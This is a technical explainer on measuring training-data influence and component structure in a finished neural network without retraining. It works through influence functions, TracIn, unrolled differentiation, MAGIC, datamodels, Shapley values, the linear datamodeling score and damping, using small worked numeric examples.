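# Analyzing data influence and internal structure in a trained neural network without retraining it

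## What can be asked of a finished model

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much a model's behavior depends on them. Interpretability research studies how a network's parts divide its computation. One group of methods addresses both topics in a fixed model, a trained network with its final weights, without retraining it on different data. Influence functions, the oldest of these methods, go back to statistics papers of the 1970s and early 1980s. Newer methods, from 2025 on, draw on statistical physics. They sample slightly altered copies of the trained weights and measure how the model's losses on different inputs vary together across these copies.

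Suppose someone downloads Olmo 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, and it outputs a sentence linking the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair. The user can ask which training texts that sentence depends on and which parts of the network produce it. The sentence is called the query because it is the output whose dependence on the training data the user wants to measure.

A text search comes close to answering the question about texts. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for earlier Olmo models. It finds stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data, some 3.2 billion documents, and shows the matching documents in about 4.5 seconds. In one of the paper's examples, it finds pages that match a sentence about the Space Needle. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the reply. The same fact may appear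 in different words on many other pages, and the model might well have produced the same sentence without the matching page. Whether a reply depends on a page is a question of what would change if the data were different, and finding identical words doesn't test that.

What a user can do beyond text search depends on what the developer released. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into words and pieces of words), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The definition does not require training data. Meta's Llama 3, for example, has open weights but undisclosed data. According to *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), developers withhold data because it includes licensed material they may not share or personal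 information, or because releasing it could expose them to lawsuits. For Olmo 3, by contrast, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data for every stage of training and the intermediate versions of the model (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The Abu Dhabi institute IFM did much the same in September 2026 for models of up to 375 billion parameters, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Still, researchers often have only the final weights, as Ai2, the research institute behind Olmo, remarked that November.

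### Weights, losses and components

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The full list of weights is written w. A language model takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the formula to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The loss on a token of the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2, and 4.6 for 1/100. The loss on text i, written ℓᵢ(w), is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

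Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch after batch, to lower the total loss

L(w) = s₁ℓ₁(w) + s₂ℓ₂(w) + … + sₙℓₙ(w).

The factor sᵢ sets how much example i counts in training and is normally 1. Setting it to 0 leaves the example out, and setting it to 1.01 makes the example count 1% more. Training ends at the weights w*.

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight in the network increases. Training steps move the weights against the gradient. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of weight space.

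A model with a single weight w can illustrate these quantities. Suppose it has two training examples, with losses ℓ₁ = (w − 1)² and ℓ₂ = (w + 1)². The total loss is 2w² + 2, which is lowest at w* = 0. The gradients of the two losses there are −2 and +2, which cancel, as they must at a minimum, though neither loss is at its own lowest point. The Hessian of the total is 4. Moving w to 0.1 raises the total by only one percent, from 2 to 2.02, but changes each example's loss by about a fifth, with ℓ₁ falling from 1 to 0.81 and ℓ₂ rising from 1 to 1.21.

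Covariance measures that pattern. Suppose w takes the values 0.1 and −0.1 equally often. Each loss is then either 0.2 above or 0.2 below its own average, and one is always above when the other is below. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations, here −0.04. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1; here it is exactly −1. A text whose loss varies widely can have a large covariance with almost every other text. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore use correlation to compare individual tokens in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

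These definitions are the same for a large network, but the gradient and Hessian are much larger. One of the models in that work, Pythia-2.8B, has 2.8 billion weights. Its gradient is a list of 2.8 billion numbers, and its Hessian would have nearly 8 quintillion entries (an 8 followed by 18 zeros). That matrix is too large to store in practice, so much of the technical effort in this field goes into approximating it or avoiding it.

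The weights are also organized into components. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token position carries a long vector of numbers and each layer adds something to it. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much to take from each earlier one, then adds the resulting mixture to the vector. Some heads help to continue a sequence that has already occurred once in the text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A component is one attention head or one MLP block. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a component more generally as a subset of the weights, which makes it possible to vary one head's weights while holding all the others at their trained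 values. The paper's test case is a small transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks.

### Three levels of access

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several problems that attribution research had been mixing up. The problems differ in what the investigator has besides the training data.

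| Access | What the investigator can do | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm, ready to run again | Retrain on altered data and compare the results | The training procedure, and what an example contributes to the models that come out of it |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) and settings such as the learning rate | Follow an example's effect through the run | One particular training run, and what the example contributed along its path |
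| The final model only | Perturb the finished model | The model itself, and how sensitive it is to the example now |

In principle, Olmo 3 offers all of this. The code and data are public, so anyone can delete the Space Needle page and train again. But Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32B reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Leave-one-out retraining, which repeats the training without one example and records the change, would cost $2.75 billion for a thousand documents at that price. Wei and colleagues count a model as final-model-only if rerunning its training algorithm is too expensive, even when the algorithm is available. Retraining or tracing through the run is much more practical for small models, such as the five in Ai2's *Introducing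 Olmicro*, which range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with checkpoints and training code.

An example's contribution is what it did during the original training, and the final weights hold no usable record of that. They don't show whether the model was trained on the Space Needle page on the first day or the last, or which other pages it had already learned the same fact from. Wei and colleagues therefore replace contribution with sensitivity, which is how the finished model would respond if the example's weight in training changed now. Their reference procedure is to continue training from w* with and without the example and compare the results.

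For some models the replacement doesn't change the answer. If the total loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, then training ends at that point wherever it starts. In the one-weight model above, dropping the first example leaves the loss (w + 1)², and training reaches w = −1 whether it restarts from a random value or continues from 0. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their loss surfaces have many low regions, and which one a run ends up in depends on where it started and on the order of the data. On two small regression datasets, Wei and colleagues found that gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with leave-one-out retraining, although the same kinds of scores correlated far better with further training. These results show that contribution and sensitivity can't be substituted for each other without a check, but two small datasets don't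 establish how much they differ in a large language model.

A text can have a tiny measured sensitivity even if it contributed a lot early in training. This happens when the model has learned it so thoroughly that the loss on the text is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Counting the text slightly more or less would then barely move the weights.

Sensitivity is useful in its own right, though, because it describes the trained model itself. Retraining with a new random seed produces a different network, so its results describe what a training recipe tends to produce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, makes the related point that only access to the trained model lets an auditor inspect the specific model that people will use. Someone with a copyright claim has reason to care about contribution, but sensitivity is more useful for deciding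 whether to deploy or modify an existing model.

### What "without retraining" leaves open

"Without retraining" here means without a new training run from random weights, so a method may still change the weights temporarily. The methods that need the least computation leave the weights fixed. They compute the gradients of the query and of the training texts at the trained weights w* and compare them, with or without a correction from the Hessian. Other methods train the model further for a short time. Sampling methods take gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back toward w*, and record the losses at each point they reach. The altered copies are discarded after the measurement, and the downloaded model is unchanged.

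Short training runs and sampling can give different results. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) stresses that a sampled response is an average over many weight settings near the current one, whereas continuing the training shows what the network does next. This difference matters for predicting the effect of a planned fine-tuning run, but the average may be good enough for comparing how a model treats different texts.

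All of this requires the model's weights. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes situations with less access, in which an outsider knows only the architecture, can only send queries, or has no access to the model at all. Most methods for a fixed model also need the training data, or a sample of it, for two purposes. The data supplies the texts to score, and it defines the total loss, whose slopes and curvature determine which changes to the weights count as small. A sample can serve the second purpose, as when Kreer and colleagues draw a small random batch at every sampling step. Scoring requires the documents themselves, since any document missing from the sample gets no score.

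Llama 3's training data is secret, but a user can still choose a text and measure the model's sensitivity to it. Wei and colleagues see no obstacle to further training on examples outside the original training set. A text outside that set contributed nothing to the model, but its sensitivity score may be high because it resembles texts that were in the set. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the developer trained on that text.

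### One measurement for texts and components

The effect from the one-weight example connects data influence and internal structure, though the two seem to require different tools. A change in the weights that barely affects the overall loss can raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, and Baker and colleagues rely on this effect in their small transformer. Changes confined to one attention head have a large effect on the loss for tokens that the head helps to predict and a slight effect for the rest.

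We can therefore sample many weight settings near w* and record the losses on a training text i and the query j at each one. Kreer and colleagues use a standard result from statistical physics: the negative of the covariance between these two losses equals the rate at which the query's average loss changes as sᵢ grows. In the one-weight model the covariance was −0.04, so the rate is 0.04, and giving the first example more weight does raise the loss on the second.

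The result holds for any quantity φ that one can compute from the weights:

rate of change of the average of φ as sᵢ grows = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

If φ is the loss on a query, the formula gives the influence of a text. If φ is instead the rise in overall loss when only one head's weights move, the same formula, applied to a small shift in the data distribution, gives that head's response, called its susceptibility. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on a dataset as φ, so its susceptibilities relate data to data. *Patterning* (2026) collects the responses of all components to a single token into one vector. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers, and again obtains the response to a change in the data from fluctuations of the weights under the unchanged data.

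Baker and colleagues arrange such responses in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Similar rows indicate that the network handles those tokens alike, and similar columns indicate that those heads do related work.

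## Retraining and tracing through training

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it. For example, suppose a model has one weight w, the training data are the points 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a point x is ½(w − x)². The total loss is lowest at the mean of the points, so training on all three gives w* = 3. The query is the loss on the point 2, which is 0.5 at w*. Retraining without 6 gives w = 1.5, and the loss on 2 falls to 0.125. Including 6 in the data therefore raised that loss by 0.375.

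With so few points, we can list the result for every possible training set. For the first row, we assume that an untrained model has w = 0.

| Points in the training set | Weight after training | Loss on the point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1, 6 | 3.5 | 1.125 |
| 2, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

### Leaving out one example or many

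Leave-one-out retraining uses only the last four rows. Removing 1 raises the loss on 2 by 1.5, removing 2 itself raises it by 0.625, and removing 6 lowers it by 0.375. A dataset of N examples requires N new training runs, though every query can use the same retrained models. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, would require 50,000 runs.

These effects aren't additive. Removing 1 and 6 together lowers the loss by 0.5, even though removing them separately changes it by +1.5 and −0.375, which sum to +1.125. Redundant examples cause a similar problem. If two web pages state the same fact, deleting only one may change nothing, and leave-one-out retraining then gives both a score near zero.

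*Datamodels* (2022) instead trains many models, each on a random subset of the data (half of it, for example), and records each model's output on the query. A linear regression then fits one coefficient per training example, so that the coefficients of the examples in a subset add up to the predicted output. On CIFAR-10, the predictions for new subsets almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each subset. But fitting 50,000 coefficients requires at least 50,000 trained models, unless the regression makes a further assumption, such as that most coefficients are zero.

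A linear fit is also reliable only for training sets like those used to fit it. In the three-point example, coefficients of −0.375, 0.5 and 1.5 for the points 1, 2 and 6 reproduce the losses for all three pairs exactly. For the full dataset, they predict a loss of 1.625, but the true loss is 0.5.

Data Shapley values divide the credit for a model's performance among its training points. *Data Shapley* (2019) sets out fairness conditions that leave-one-out scores fail to meet. For instance, two points that are interchangeable in every subset should get the same value, and a point that never changes the performance should get zero. The method comes from game theory, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes the training points as players and the model's fit to test data as the payoff. A point's value is the change in performance when it is added to the training set, averaged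 over all possible orders of adding the points one at a time.

Performance here is minus the loss on 2. If 6 is added first, the loss rises from 2 to 8, and if it is added last, the loss rises only from 0.125 to 0.5. Averaged over all six orders, the value of 6 is −2.5625. The values of 1 and 2 are 2.125 and 1.9375, and the three values sum to 1.5, the total improvement from the untrained model to the trained one. An exact calculation requires training a model on every nonempty subset, which takes seven runs for three points, but for CIFAR-10 the number of runs has more than 15,000 digits. In practice people estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orders, which still takes many runs.

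### The linear datamodeling score

Cheaper attribution methods produce scores without any of this retraining, and researchers usually test them with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, computed it as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their results on the query.
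3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).
5. Repeat for many queries and average.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than chance. Even exact leave-one-out effects can rank subsets badly. Suppose we use them as scores in the three-point example and remove two points at a time. The predicted changes in the loss are 2.125 for removing 1 and 2, 1.125 for removing 1 and 6, and 0.25 for removing 2 and 6. The true changes are 7.5, −0.5 and 0. The second and third subsets swap places in the ranking, so the LDS is 0.5.

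Only the ranking counts, so a method's score doesn't drop if its predictions are all ten times too large. The score also depends on how much data the test removes and how it handles random seeds. Bae and colleagues mostly report results for random halves of the data and average over 5 to 100 seeds. Other papers remove 1% and keep the seed fixed, so their results aren't directly comparable. The test takes a lot of compute. With 20 seeds per subset, CIFAR-10 alone took 2,000 training runs.

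### Gradient products at checkpoints

If the developer saved checkpoints, we can study an example's role without retraining. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the query's loss through training. A training step on example i moves the weights against the gradient of ℓᵢ, in proportion to the learning rate α. To a first approximation, the step lowers the query's loss ℓⱼ by α times the dot product of the gradients of ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If the gradients point in similar directions, training on i also helps with j.

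Ideally one would add up these products over every step that used example i. The practical version adds them up over a few checkpoints w₁, …, w_C:

TracIn(i, j) = α₁ ∇ℓᵢ(w₁)·∇ℓⱼ(w₁) + … + α_C ∇ℓᵢ(w_C)·∇ℓⱼ(w_C).

This needs only the checkpoints, learning rates and gradients, and Pruthi and colleagues reduce the work further by using selected layers. But the shortcuts introduce errors. The exact version assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the checkpoint version also assumes that training visits every example once between checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*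 (2026) offers a corrected formula for AdamW, a common optimizer that doesn't follow the plain gradient. Errors from the approximation itself depend mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Even if all these errors were small, a deeper problem would remain. TracIn describes what happened along one training path, not what would have happened without a given point. Take two checkpoints in the three-point example, one at w = 0 and one at w = 3, with a learning rate of 0.1. At w = 0 the gradients for the points 6 and 2 are −6 and −2, with a product of 12. At w = 3 they are −3 and 1, with a product of −3. The TracIn score is 0.1 × (12 − 3) = 0.9, which means that 6 lowered the loss on 2. Yet retraining without 6 gives a lower loss on 2. Early in training, 6 did pull the weight toward 2, but the points 1 and 2 would have done so without it. Bae and colleagues also call TracIn's connection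 to retraining unclear, though they note that it has worked well for finding mislabeled data and choosing fine-tuning data.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling does address the counterfactual. It treats the whole training run as one long formula and computes how the final weights would change if example i counted slightly more. Call this derivative r. When a step uses example i, r changes by the rule

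r_new = (I − αH) r − α∇ℓᵢ(w),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss for that step. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of the current one.

Suppose training on the three points starts at w = 0 and stops after two steps, again with a learning rate of 0.1. Then w goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1.53, and r for the point 6 goes from 0 to 0.6 to 0.93. More weight on 6 would push w up, closer to 2, so 6 is helpful at this stage. Retraining for two steps without 6 confirms this, since it ends at w = 0.54, where the loss on 2 is 1.07 instead of 0.11. For a model trained to the end, 6 is harmful. Whether an example helps can therefore depend on when training stopped, and unrolling accounts for this.

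The usual way to compute the derivative runs backward from the last step and needs the weights from every step in between. As of 2024, the largest model to which Bae and colleagues knew of anyone applying exact unrolling had 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, is an approximation that divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Over a segment of K steps, a constant gradient in a direction of curvature σ has an effect proportional to

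(1 − e^(−αKσ)) / σ.

This is close to 1/σ in steep directions, because the weights have had time to converge, and close to αK in flat directions, because the effect builds up with every step. Each later segment multiplies the result by its own e^(−αKσ), so the effect of early data fades quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian (EK-FAC). They tested it on models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, and from a single training run it had a higher LDS than TracIn, influence functions and the other methods they tried. When they averaged scores over ten models, it still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not fully converged and for models trained on two datasets in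 turn. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages. TracIn did better than influence functions on the unconverged models, although it did worse on the others.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly instead of approximating it. It fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so that the same dataset always produces the same model. An algorithm called REPLAY then works backward through training, recomputing the model's intermediate weights from a few saved checkpoints. One pass gives the metagradient, which is the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight given to each training example.

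MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed at random, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, it reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. The Gemma experiment covers only fine-tuning on instruction data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it doesn't attribute anything to the pretraining data. Accuracy also falls as the test removes more data, since a derivative describes small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower figures for MAGIC on CIFAR-10, 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, it reports more than 0.99 at both removal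 levels.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in an example's weight must not cause a large change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first is enough to fix this, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, one query takes 15 minutes on an A100 chip, which is 20 to 100 times faster than two established methods, EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK (which compares compressed gradients). But those methods need about the same computation for a thousand queries as for one, whereas MAGIC needs a thousand times as much.

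Chen and colleagues try to reduce this computation. One backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query, so they choose a few informative mixtures and use the results to estimate the scores of all the individual queries. Each backward pass also needs an extra forward pass. For 500 queries, their method SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, again with 1% of the data removed. The figures for the language model were 0.39 and 0.55. SPELL beats the alternatives at the same budget, but with a fifth of the passes that exact metagradients need, it reaches only about half their accuracy. Exact metagradients remain attractive when there is only one query. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, uses MAGIC to measure how each recorded demonstration affects the performance of a robot's control policy.

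### Random seeds and distributional attribution

Retraining with a new seed gives a different model, and removing one example from a large dataset typically has a much smaller effect than changing the seed. This complicates treating retraining as the truth that other methods should match, as the discussion so far has done.

A rough calculation shows how many runs it can take to measure the effect of removing one example. Suppose the query's loss varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and removing the example shifts its average by δ. With R runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For δ to be twice the standard error, R must be 8(σ/δ)². That is 800 runs per dataset if δ is a tenth of σ, and 80,000 if it is a hundredth. Consistent with this, every method Bae and colleagues tested had a much lower LDS when the test removed only a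 single example.

Fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, removes this noise, but the result then applies only to how this particular run would have gone with different data. One seed isn't enough to show what the training procedure tends to produce. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried to trace a behavior planted in a language model of 1.5 billion weights to the sampled replies that had produced it during reinforcement learning. The scores for individual replies changed from seed to seed. On two of three seeds, ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behavior, did at least as well as the best attribution method. This is a small study by one author, but it is a reason to be cautious about conclusions from a single run.

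Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training. They treat a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. They propose several measures of this change. Mean influence is the shift in the average result, and the LDS tests how well a method predicts that shift. Variance influence is the change in how much results differ between runs. Wasserstein influence is how far one would have to move the distribution with the example to turn it into the distribution without it.

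These measures can disagree completely. If a query's loss is 0.5 in every run with an example, but without it is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half, the example's mean influence is zero. But removing it raises the variance from 0 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.4, so the loss becomes much less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a small regression problem, where removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the results far more uncertain. A different point had the largest mean influence. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they predicted which images to remove to make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

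They also give less weight to failed leave-one-out tests, which other researchers have used as evidence against influence functions. They argue that a method may predict the change in the distribution well and still correlate poorly with individual retraining runs, because the runs are mostly noise. That seems right, but it also means that a failed leave-one-out test alone is little evidence for or against the method.

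### When retraining is out of reach

Retraining can show what the same training procedure would have produced from different data. It works for examples that mattered only early in training and for large deletions, where derivative-based estimates are no longer accurate. A method that has only the final weights can at best predict these outcomes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, if training converges to a minimum under certain conditions, the derivative from unrolling approaches the one from influence functions, except for a component along perfectly flat directions of the loss. That component depends on the history of the run, so nobody can recover it from the final weights. In their experiment on a small regression dataset, it hardly affected the predictions, and the two methods' results had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. It is harder to say whether this component is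 equally harmless in a large language model.

Computing an LDS, the obvious check for such a model, would be prohibitively expensive. It would take 500 training runs, with five seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. At the earlier estimate of $2.75 million for one full run of Olmo 3 32B, and assuming that training on half the data costs half as much, the 500 runs would cost about $690 million. An outsider could not retrain Llama 3 or trace its training at any price, because its data is secret.

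## Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of adding or removing a training example, using only the model's final weights. The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few data points can shift an estimate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, credit it to a 1974 paper by Hampel. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning and cited papers by Cook and Weisberg from 1977 to 1982. Those statisticians mostly studied small problems, in one case with 24 data points and 10 parameters, and could often solve them exactly.

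### Differentiating the minimum

The derivation starts from the total loss, in which example i has weight sᵢ. At the trained weights w* the gradients cancel:

s₁∇ℓ₁(w*) + … + sₙ∇ℓₙ(w*) = 0.

Now let sᵢ grow slightly. The minimum moves, but the gradients must cancel at the new minimum too, so the left side has to stay at zero. Two things change it. Example i's own gradient counts a little more, which adds ∇ℓᵢ(w*), and the movement of the weights changes all the gradients, which adds H times that movement. These two effects must cancel:

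∇ℓᵢ(w*) + H (dw*/dsᵢ) = 0, so dw*/dsᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w*).

For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of example i on φ:

dφ/dsᵢ = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*).

From right to left, the formula has three parts. The gradient of ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the example pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian divides that pull by the curvature in each direction, because the weights move less where moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The dot product with ∇φ converts the movement into a change in φ. If φ is the query's loss, a positive influence means that more weight on example i would raise the loss. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a model's reply as φ, so a positive score in their work means that the text makes the reply more likely.

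The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example gets a helpful or harmful score, as well as the size of that score. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help and every 1 seemed to hurt. With the full formula, many of the 7s were harmful, because they looked so different from the test image that they made the model less confident about it.

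### From a derivative to a removal

In the three-point example, the data are 1, 2 and 6, and training ends at w* = 3. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 3. The gradient of the loss on 6 is −3, so w* moves at a rate of −(1/3)(−3) = 1 as the weight on 6 grows. The query is the loss on 2, which has a gradient of 1, so the influence of 6 on it is 1 × 1 = +1.

Removing 6 lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the formula predicts that w and the query's loss each fall by 1. That would make the loss −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. Retraining lowers w by 1.5 and the loss by 0.375.

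The formula extrapolates linearly from the current slope, but w and the query's loss both change nonlinearly with the weight s on the point 6. The minimum lies at w = (3 + 6s)/(2 + s), and its slope with respect to s is 9/(2 + s)². This slope increases from 1 at s = 1 to 2.25 at s = 0 because the Hessian shrinks from 3 to 2 as the point is removed. As w moves from 3 to 1.5, the query's loss falls to zero at w = 2 and then rises again.

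The estimate is accurate for small changes. Lowering the weight on 6 by 1% lowers the query's loss by 0.00998, close to the predicted 0.01. Removing one example from a large dataset is usually a small change. If the data held 1,000 copies of each point, deleting one copy of 6 would change w by −0.0010003, and the formula predicts −0.001.

The predicted ranking is correct even in the three-point case. The predicted changes from removing 1, 2 and 6 are +0.67, +0.33 and −1, and the true changes are +1.5, +0.625 and −0.375.

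Influence functions can also estimate the effect of changing a training example, by subtracting the old version's influence from the new version's. Koh and Liang used this to alter training images in ways that people can't see. They tested the alterations by retraining the top layer of an image network that told dogs from fish. Taking 591 test photos one at a time, they could flip the network's prediction on 335 of them by altering a single training image.

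In another experiment, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. For one misjudged child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

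### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, and the formula describes how that minimum moves. Developers of large models usually stop training earlier, to save computation and avoid overfitting, so the gradients of the training examples don't sum to zero and the model isn't at a minimum. The Hessian may also have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions.

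The classical influence function also assumes that H has an inverse. Large networks have many more weights than the data can determine, so some combined changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and H has no inverse. Kreer and colleagues call the function ill-defined for such singular models.

And it assumes a small change. Koh and Liang left the effect of removing a whole subpopulation as an open question.

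Finally, the formula requires the losses to have second derivatives, but many networks contain functions with a kink, where the slope jumps. Koh and Liang tested a linear classifier with a kinked loss and found that the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they smoothed the kink for the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

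### A flat direction and damping

The problem with the inverse occurs even in a model with two weights, u and v, and the loss (u + v)². Every point with u + v = 0 is a minimum. Every entry of the 2 × 2 Hessian is 2. Its eigenvalue is 4 in the direction where u and v increase equally, and 0 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. The Hessian has no inverse because computing one would require dividing by the zero eigenvalue.

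Suppose the model is at u = v = 0, and we add an example with loss ½(u − 1)² and a tiny weight. However small the weight is, the new minimum is at u = 1, v = −1, where both losses are zero. The minimum moves a fixed distance in response to an arbitrarily small change, so its rate of change is infinite.

Damping removes the infinity. It adds a penalty of γ/2 times the squared distance from w* to the loss, which replaces H with H + γI. The eigenvalues become 4 + γ and γ, and the inverse exists. The influence of the new example now depends on the query and on γ:

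| Damping γ | Influence on u + v | Influence on u |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 5.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.1 |

The sum u + v changes only along the steep direction, and the influence on it settles near 1/4 as γ shrinks. The influence on u alone keeps growing, because the data don't constrain the flat direction and only the damping limits movement there. The score for a query like u therefore depends mostly on the investigator's choice of γ.

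Wei and colleagues give two reasons for damping besides making the matrix invertible. It keeps the estimated movement small enough for a quadratic approximation of the loss to be reasonable. It also prevents the estimate from diverging along directions of negative curvature, if γ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Kreer and colleagues use the same quadratic pull toward w* to keep their sampled weights near the trained ones.

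Koh and Liang applied damping of 0.01 to a small convolutional network that had 2,616 weights and hadn't converged. Predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by training for 30,000 more steps from the trained weights, rather than retraining from scratch.

### Formulas for a model that has not converged

Wei and colleagues derive a version of the formula that doesn't assume a minimum. Let Δ be the estimated movement of the weights if training continued on the full data:

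Δ = −(H + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(w).

The effect of giving example i more weight is then the change in the endpoint of this further training, per unit of sᵢ:

−(H + γI)⁻¹ (∇ℓᵢ(w) + HᵢΔ),

where Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i alone. The extra term HᵢΔ accounts for the fact that example i's gradient will be different once the weights have moved. At a minimum Δ is zero, and the formula reduces to the damped influence function.

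When the three-point model is stopped after two steps, w = 1.53 and the total gradient is −4.41. Without damping, Δ = 4.41/3 = 1.47, and further training would end at w = 3. The gradient for the point 6 is −4.47. The ordinary formula gives a rate of 4.47/3 = 1.49, while the corrected formula gives (4.47 − 1.47)/3 = 1, which is the true rate at the minimum, w = 3.

Existing methods omit the correction, as do Wei and colleagues in their experiments. Near a minimum, the bracketed expression is approximately the gradient of ℓᵢ at w + Δ. One could therefore approximate the correction without computing Hᵢ, by training a little further and taking ordinary gradients at the new weights.

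Grosse and colleagues deal with convergence differently. They use the proximal Bregman response function, defined in a 2022 paper by Bae and others, which gives the result of a modified training problem that starts from the trained model. Its objective penalizes any change in the model's outputs on the training data, adds the loss on example i with a small weight, and includes the damping penalty. For squared error, the penalty on an output is half the squared difference from its current value. When the added loss on example i has zero weight, the model's current parameters already minimize this objective, no matter how early training stopped.

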